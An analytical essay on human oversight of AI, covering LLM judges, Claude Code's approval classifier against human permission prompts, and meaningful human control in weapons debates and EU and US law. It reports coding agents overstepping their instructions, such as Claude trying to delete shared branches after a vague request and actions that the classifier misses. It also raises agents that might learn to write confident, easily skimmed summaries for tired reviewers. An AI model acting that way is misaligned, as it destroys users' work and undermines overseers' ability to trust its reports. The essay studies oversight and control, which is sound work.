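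Experts can be very consistent on clearly defined tasks. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) used six LLM judges to check translations from ordinary language into formal logic. Two experts then independently labelled a sample of 599 translations, chosen to include many on which the judges disagreed. The experts differed on only three. They resolved two of these by discussion and still disagreed on the third.

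Another problem is that two models can agree so often that the second adds little as a check on the first. In *SciIntBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether AI responses respected the norms of scientific research. They agreed with each other 96.3% of the time, but each agreed with the majority of three human annotators only about 91% of the time. If their disagreements with the human majority were unrelated, the models would have agreed with each other at most 84% of the time. The human comparison used a smaller sample, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable. Either the two models share many mistakes or they are both right where the people are wrong, and the second model adds little in both cases.

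Language models can be much less consistent than people when the task is more open than choosing a label. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) revisited a 2016 competition in which each team of statisticians wrote one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 data sets. The organisers knew the true effects because they had generated the outcomes. Perrett and colleagues gave the competition's instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 twenty times, and it wrote one program each time.

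Three of the programs didn't run. Eight did about as well as the middle of the original field. Two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, when an effect of 0.8 standard deviations would count as large. The experts did better on average and their results varied less, even though the experts came from different teams and used different methods, while the programs all came from one model with one prompt.

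This is weak evidence about LLM judges. Writing a statistical program can go wrong in many more ways than choosing between two labels, and the people were specialists who had chosen to compete. Newer models are much better at this kind of work, and an agent that tested its programs on sample data would probably have caught the worst failures. But the study shows that consistency depends on the task as well as on the model. A company can't assume that a model that labels posts reliably will also write assessments or plan investigations reliably. It has to run each task several times and look at the worst result as well as the average.

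### Judging proposals for safety research

AI companies would like models to help judge research, where experts often disagree and there may be no correct answer to check against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. A model that did this well might replace some of the researchers' feedback.

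Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each group of three proposals. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer.

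The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the correct answer 60% of the time. Most of the others did no better than the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would be correct 77% of the time, based on how often colleagues who had not taken part in the discussion gave scores that favored the same answer.

On this evidence, models shouldn't yet replace researchers in judging proposals. But the gap is a weaker guide to who has better judgment. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, so on most proposals the researchers had hardly any shared opinion for a model to predict. The 77% applies to a small set of pairs chosen by rules that raised agreement between researchers. A model with better judgment than the researchers would also lose points whenever it disagreed with them. To find out who is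 right, someone would have to carry out many of the proposals and see which produced useful results.

But some of the models' errors are clearly faults. Reversing the order of two proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, although the order has nothing to do with quality. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs.

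The researchers and the models might both do better with more time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had also done little reasoning and could not search the web. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but no other model improved in both versions of the test.

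Newer models don't necessarily do better. Claude Opus 5 came out after Fable 5, but chance could explain its score. With only 92 pairs, even the lowest score, about 41%, is statistically hard to distinguish from 50%, so small differences between models mean little.

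## Approving the actions of coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer. They can make mistakes, such as deleting a company's database, so they have usually asked a person to approve risky commands first. Such mistakes are usually obvious afterwards, whereas researchers may never agree on which of two safety proposals is better. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, so that a classifier (a second AI model that decides which actions are safe) does most of the approving.

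Anthropic's main evidence is a test in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. This is a good reason to stop asking people to approve every command, but it is weaker evidence against human review in general, because the test used ordinary permission prompts, and people seem to do better when they can see what an action will do.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

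Claude Code works in small steps, such as reading a file, changing some code or running a test. A permission prompt pauses it before a step so the user can allow or deny it. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code still required approval by default for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

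A long session can produce hundreds of approval prompts, and many users tire of them or turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in that script.

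Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. It also doesn't show that users trust the agent, since repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out. A company needs to know the catch rate, which approval records, like override records, don't show.

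A clearer sign of trouble is that many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Those sessions had no review, so adding the classifier is almost certainly an improvement.

### How the classifier decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing code inside the project, go ahead without review. The classifier checks the rest against the user's instructions and more than twenty rules on actions such as irreversible deletion and sending data outside the company. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged.

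In one incident, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old working copies of the code. Claude tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. The classifier should block this because the request was vague and the deletion was permanent. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

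In March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in sessions by Anthropic staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. Users have an advantage in judging this because they know what they meant.

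### What people and the classifier caught

For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

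The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

This is a much better test than an agreement score because the right answer was known in advance. The classifier did better because it caught more errors, not because it was more consistent.

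The testers' marginal catches were the six commands that only they stopped. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 16. They caught only six, so the commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too.

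At that rate, adding a person to the classifier prevents one more mistake for every 176 dangerous commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone would have to answer about 176,000 prompts to prevent one mistake, which would take more than 240 hours at five seconds a prompt. By the break-even calculation for overrides, this would be a waste of time for most commands, though it could be worthwhile if the mistake would destroy a company's main database.

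### How far the result applies

The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter much. Developers would probably be more careful with a database that their employer depends on.

But developers who care about their code don't necessarily check an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, possibly because they used agents more. The answers were self-reported and the sample was not representative, but the survey suggests that having no stake in the code doesn't fully explain the testers' poor results.

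Fatigue may explain some of the misses. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session, so fatigue that built up during the session can't be the main reason. Other possible causes are the design of the prompts, the low stakes and habits from earlier work.

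Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets Claude work for hours without interruption. The company has not published how many different commands it used or how it chose them. If the commands closely matched the classifier's rules, the 89% may be too high, although the classifier also caught 83% of the real actions in the March test. If Anthropic used only a few different commands, the six marginal catches may be weak evidence about other kinds of mistakes. Even so, the gap between 14% and 89% is so large that these problems are unlikely to reverse the result for similar prompts.

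Data from real use point the same way but are harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. About half of users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, so some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions may have had no human reviewer.

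### What reviewers are asked to approve

Before starting a large task, Claude can ask the user to approve a plan. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. This shows that users are willing to object when they can judge what they are approving. It doesn't show that they catch more errors in plans, since a user may reject a safe plan because they want something else. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information. Most prompts show a single line of code, which gives reviewers the least.

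Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better prompts help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks fine, but the file contains the full invoices. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about requests from agents, using one of four designs:

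| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Chance could explain the difference between the last two designs. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than a developer does. That may be why they stopped 45% of the unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study.

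Reviewers also took twice as long with the best design as with the shortest. For someone who answers 200 prompts a day, an extra 17 seconds per prompt would add almost an hour. A company could easily spend the extra time on the few actions that could do serious damage, but not on every command.

People also did better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. The prompts described each action in plain language, and there were too few of them to cause much fatigue. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight,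 which nobody had requested but many travellers would appreciate.

A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged. The model flagged all seven that went too far, but people approved 46% of them. So even a filter that catches every problem may not help much if a person makes the final decision. Claude Code's classifier avoids this by blocking actions itself, and asks the user only in some cases.

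In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer display of an agent's work and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy barely improved, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

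Someone who reviews a plan is not necessarily making an independent judgment either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts study data with the help of a coding agent. For each of four decisions, the researchers randomly chose which of two reasonable methods the agent would favour. The analysts used the favoured method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Following the agent was not an error, since both methods were reasonable, but a developer who approves a plan may likewise be accepting the agent's reasoning instead of checking it.

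### Amazon's case for accountability

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that companies rely too much on a human in the loop. People are "not terribly consistent", he said in an interview covered by The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. An emergency room nurse responds to every alarm on the first day, but after weeks of false alarms starts to ignore some, and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine calls this the normalization of deviance, in which shortcuts that cause no visible harm gradually become normal. He expects the same to happen to people who approve an agent's actions.

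The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study supports him. But the problem is that reviewers miss dangerous commands, not that they are inconsistent. His example also suggests another solution, since a hospital with too many false alarms should fix the alarms before it stops relying on its nurses.

Brandwine instead proposes "accountability end to end", in which whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does, even if they approved none of its actions. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show that an agent acted on Brandwine's behalf, not that he acted himself. According to The Next Web, IBM similarly wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development, and warns that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". This resembles the complaint about liability sponges, in that the blame falls on whoever clicked "approve".

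This approach places responsibility on people who can do more to prevent harm, because they decide what the agent can access. Holding someone responsible doesn't by itself stop an agent from deleting a database, so Amazon also bans certain destructive actions, caps each agent's privileges and adjusts its permissions to the task. These limits block many of the harmful actions that a reviewer would otherwise have to catch.

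Limits set in advance work only as well as the rules people write. A third group in Yan's study wrote its own rules for actions such as spending money or deleting files. For 81% of the rules, people chose to have the assistant ask them each time. They blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, a smaller share than the group asked to approve each action individually. Amazon's security engineers would presumably write stricter rules.

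### Agents that wear out their reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues agree that reviewers stop paying attention, but blame the way companies design agents. Developers have to do their own work while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and results faster than they can read them. Over time, they may also lose the skills they need to judge its work.

The argument builds on the problem of lost skills, which Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Operators of a highly automated system also know less about what it is doing, so they are least prepared to take over in the rare cases when they are most needed.

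Mitchell and colleagues propose changing both the agents and the reviewer's job. An agent could finish a meaningful piece of work and present all the changes together, instead of asking about each one. It could require explicit verification and offer alternatives before a step with serious consequences. Employers could rotate reviewers, schedule breaks and drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. They could also plant known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

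Careless approvals could make future agents harder to review. If a company trains its agents on approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk rather than something they have observed.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and the reviewer has to follow a much more complicated process. That difference is real, but some users seem to be adapting. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users more often turned on automatic approval but also more often interrupted the agent. These users may have stopped approving every step while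 still supervising the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues answer another objection, that better-aligned AI will make human review unnecessary. They argue that some failures are unavoidable when agents have to serve people with conflicting needs, and that training on the ratings of worn-out reviewers could itself make agents worse. These are good reasons to keep some human review, but they don't show that people should approve individual commands. The best prompt in Hossain's experiment let through 24% of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's classifier let through 11% of dangerous commands. The studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better prompts alone may not be enough to beat the classifier at routine checks.

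### Keeping people for high-stakes changes

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves, instead of using auto mode, for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on. In March, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action.

The advice is sensible, but Bainbridge's irony could undermine it. A developer who has let Claude work alone for hours may know little about what it has done by the time it reaches a dangerous step. If Claude Code then shows the same kind of prompt the testers saw, the developer may well approve it. The developer also has to notice that the work has become risky enough to review by hand, which is easy to miss if auto mode is already running.

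A team can solve part of this problem in advance. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that users can write rules that make Claude Code ask before it uses particular tools, even in auto mode. A company could require approval for every change to its production database and let the classifier handle everything else. The developer would see far fewer prompts and could spend several minutes on each, using a description of what the change would do and whether anyone could undo it.

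## Meaningful human control in weapons debates and in law

Campaigners and diplomats want meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, which means that people have real influence over what a weapon does and bear responsibility for it. They want more than a person who clicks "approve" because nobody can undo a mistaken air strike, whereas a developer who wrongly lets an agent delete a database can often restore a backup. Courts and lawmakers have made similar demands for software that helps decide on loans, dismissals and prison sentences.

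Consistency is only a small part of the demands for meaningful human control. Evidence that reviewers often miss a system's errors is a bigger problem for those demands. It is a good reason to distrust the review, but it doesn't settle whether to remove the reviewer or stop using the system.

### Origins of the phrase

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the weapons debate in 2013, and governments have discussed it at the United Nations since 2014. It won wide support, perhaps partly because it is vague. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) notes that there is still no consensus on what it requires.

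Armies already had weapons that could fire without a person's approval. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2016 report that more than thirty countries had air, rocket or missile defences with a mode in which people only supervise. This is often called having a human on the loop, because the person can step in but doesn't have to approve each shot. Waiting for approval could get the defenders killed when a rocket is seconds away.

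### Arkin's case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could eventually follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth said they had mistreated noncombatants.

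A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until someone is clearly hostile. It feels no fear or desire for revenge. It can also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it may be less likely to misinterpret new information to fit an earlier conclusion. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, believing that it was diving to attack them, although the ship's own system showed it climbing.

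Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned use of force against the laws of war and block any that would break them. Arkin's standard was for autonomous weapons to do better than soldiers, not to be perfect, and he has supported a moratorium on them until they meet it.

Arkin's argument resembles Meehl's case for formulas, but Meehl had studies in which experts and formulas judged the same people. Arkin had good evidence that soldiers behave badly and almost none that a machine could tell a farmer with a shovel from a fighter with a rifle. Machines have improved a great deal since 2010, so they may now be much closer to Arkin's standard. Showing that they have reached it would require comparing them with soldiers in the same situations, including some in which an enemy is trying to fool them.

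Identical machines would also make the same mistakes, so a software fault could cause every robot in an army to misread the same gesture.

### Dignity, responsibility and unforeseen situations

Some critics would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake, so measuring its accuracy can't settle their objection. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that a person should make the decision to kill and bear its moral weight. On this view, killing by machine treats the victim as an object, because the machine doesn't understand what death is. However, a gunner who shells a distant building doesn't consider each victim either. Defenders of this argument have to explain why that is better, or accept that the argument also condemns some ordinary weapons.

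In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asks who is to blame if an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make such mistakes, the commander couldn't predict the particular attack, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for its actions.

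One reply is to hold the commander responsible for deciding to use the weapon, much as Amazon wants whoever deploys an agent to answer for it. That is fair when the commander had good information about how often and in what conditions the weapon fails, but much less fair when the weapon does something that testing gave no reason to expect.

The third objection is that war produces situations no designer foresaw. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signaled the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. He was right. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. A system that followed its rules consistently would have relayed the warning.

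Petrov's decision shows that a person can catch an error that matters more than all the others combined, but it doesn't show that people usually do. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one after misidentifying them. People supervised the batteries, but they had very little time and had learned to trust the system.

### Tracking and tracing

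*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for meaningful human control. Neither requires a person to approve each action.

The first condition, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. If commanders want to spare soldiers who surrender, the weapon must hold its fire when someone surrenders. Putting a person at the controls may not ensure this. At naviHealth, decisions could fail to respond to patients' needs even with people involved at every stage, because staff had targets to meet.

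A consistency test can show that a weapon fails at tracking, but not that it succeeds. If a weapon fires at a soldier in one run and holds its fire in another, although nothing relevant has changed, it is not responding properly to the facts. But suppose testers show a weapon 100 armed soldiers, and then the same 100 soldiers with their hands up. A weapon that would fire in all 200 cases, however often the testers repeat them, is perfectly consistent, yet it would kill 100 people who had surrendered. To test tracking, the testers need pairs of cases that differ in one fact that ought to change the decision, and they should count how often the decision changes.

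The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and recognise that others can justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a contractor updates a weapon's software and the commander has trained only on the old version. The commander may not understand what the weapon will now do, and the contractor may know nothing about the battlefield. The condition could then fail even though dozens of people were involved.

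Consistency can help a little with tracing, because a predictable weapon is easier for a commander to understand. But a consistency score is not evidence that any particular person understands the weapon or accepts responsibility for it. If officers disagree about a strike, the one who orders it is still responsible.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control" in its policy. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, says their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review some kinds of weapons before development and again before the military can use them.

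The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon, even if the weapon then selects the individual targets itself.

This flexibility makes sense for missile defence. It also makes the policy hard to violate, since the department that wants the weapon decides how much judgment is appropriate. Because a weapon can fail a test, the testing requirement may protect civilians more than the phrase does.

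### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Bessent described the agreement in three ways:

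- Humans should always be involved in any military decision that SI makes.
- SI should not be autonomous in major military actions.
- Neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

These are different commitments. The first would cover a drone's choice of a single target. The third would let a general approve an offensive in the morning and leave AI to pick thousands of targets by nightfall. None of them defines "involved", so a person who approves every strike without looking would count as involved.

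China's published account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That statement doesn't report a deal or single out weapons. The more specific commitments about military decisions come from Bessent's television interview.

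Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It may still be useful, since leaders who have privately agreed to keep humans in charge may find it harder to order the opposite. But Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so a binding version seems unlikely soon.

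An earlier commitment is narrower and clearer. In 2024 the two countries agreed that a human, not an AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. The White House included this in its written account of that year's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi. The commitment covers one rare decision that a head of state or a few officers would make, but not the warnings and advice that AI might give them. A leader with six minutes to respond to a false alarm could make a disastrous decision that still met the commitment.

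### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to purely military systems, but it regulates "high-risk" uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and medical devices. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of what the article calls "automation bias".

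Awareness may not help much. Green reports that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Crootof and colleagues mention an experiment which found that the warnings a Wisconsin court ordered for a criminal risk score had limited effects.

Article 14 concerns what a reviewer can do and sets no minimum catch rate, so a company might satisfy it with a well-designed screen and a stop button even if its reviewers missed nearly every error. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That would help, but it also concerns the conditions of review rather than the results.

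For AI that identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 also generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person wrongly accepts 30% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% get past both. If the same lookalikes fool both people, the figure stays at 30%. The second person is therefore much more useful if they judge the match without knowing what the first decided. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control, where mistakes can be especially serious.

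These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies more time to find out whether their reviewers catch the AI's errors.

### When a human counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but in those cases the person can usually still demand that a human review the decision.

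Because of the word "solely", a company could try to avoid the rule by adding an employee who approves whatever the software suggests. Some scholars think the text allows this. According to official guidance it doesn't, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Courts have also looked beyond the human's formal role. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores produced by SCHUFA, a German company that rates borrowers. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants with low scores.

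Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that the human review was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

Some American courts have been more easily satisfied. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it may not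 change any.

A human can also protect a system from legal challenge. Crootof and colleagues describe a Texas case in which teachers successfully challenged an algorithm that rated their work, because they could not check how it reached its conclusions. Such challenges are harder to win when an official has made the final decision, even if the official understood the algorithm no better than the teachers.

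### The trouble with counting disagreements

Regulators need a way to tell whether a reviewer is more than a rubber stamp. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

naviHealth penalised staff who departed from the forecast. A regulator following this guidance would make the opposite mistake by being suspicious of staff who didn't. If an AI gets 1% of cases wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides 1% of its decisions. If the regulator expected overrides in at least 5% of cases, that reviewer would have to override four correct decisions for every error they corrected.

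The EDPS offers a better definition, though not as an interpretation of the law. It calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the decisions. But it also says that organisations should presume a decision is automated when people rely heavily on the system. Its example is a risk tool whose recommendations police in Durham, England, frequently followed. As with the radiologists who came to agree with their AI, a regulator would need to know what the officers did when the tool was wrong.

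### Green's case against oversight policies

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" involvement, though none of the seven defines the term precisely.

Green first objects that people can't do what the policies require of them. Police in London who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override advice to release a defendant, and some studies found they were harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output can even make people trust it more when it is wrong.

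Some evidence points the other way. Green mentions a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Green relies on findings that people's overrides are usually wrong, but that doesn't prove that overrides do harm overall, because a missed error can do far more damage than a wrong override.

The second objection is that oversight policies make bad systems look acceptable. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the companies behind the software also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

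Even excellent reviewers couldn't make such an inaccurate system reliable. Out of 100 matches, 96 would be false. If reviewers rejected 90% of those and accepted every correct match, about 10 false matches and 4 correct ones would remain, so roughly 70% of the people the police pursued would be the wrong people.

Green adds that the policies have contradictory aims. Governments adopt algorithms because they apply rules consistently, then add people because people can be flexible. An agency that scores those people on consistency penalizes them for the flexibility they were added to provide.

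### Oversight of the institution

Green would make the agency justify the system before using it, instead of relying on an official to catch its mistakes afterwards. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would rule out police facial recognition, for example, however accurate it became. For other uses, the answer depends on how far the algorithm can be trusted and how much discretion the decision needs:

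| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with an algorithm would have to show that they can. It would run experiments first with ordinary people, because these are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will do the job. It would keep monitoring those professionals once the system was in use. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Green bases this requirement on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for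 surveillance technology.

This would have stopped some terrible systems, probably including Michigan's fraud detector. It would also be slow, and a city council may not be good at judging an experiment. Delay does harm when the algorithm is better than the officials it would help. Green's default of leaving decisions to people is safest where those people already do the job fairly well.

### The MABA-MABA trap

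Crootof and colleagues blame poor oversight on the assumption that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both. Adding a person can just as easily combine human slowness with a machine's inflexibility. They call this assumption the MABA-MABA trap. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better in air traffic control, and engineers later called such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

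A collision in 2017 shows how this can happen. The captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain distrusted its new navigation system, which had been making errors, and switched it to manual. The captain did not know that this turned off some safeguards and let sailors at different stations take over the steering without realising it. The only notice of who was steering was in tiny type. The ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, killing ten sailors. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system.

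More human control made the ship more dangerous because the designers had not made clear who was in control. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines, including screens, training and workload, as they already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

Lawmakers should also state why they require a person. Besides catching errors or hearing from the people affected, a person may be there to shut the system down in an emergency, give reasons for its decisions, help users deal with it, or simply show that someone was involved. These roles have different requirements. Someone who handles emergencies needs practice and a working off switch, while someone who gives reasons needs the file and time to read it. If the purpose is to slow decisions down, a test that counts every delay against the person will always favour removing them.

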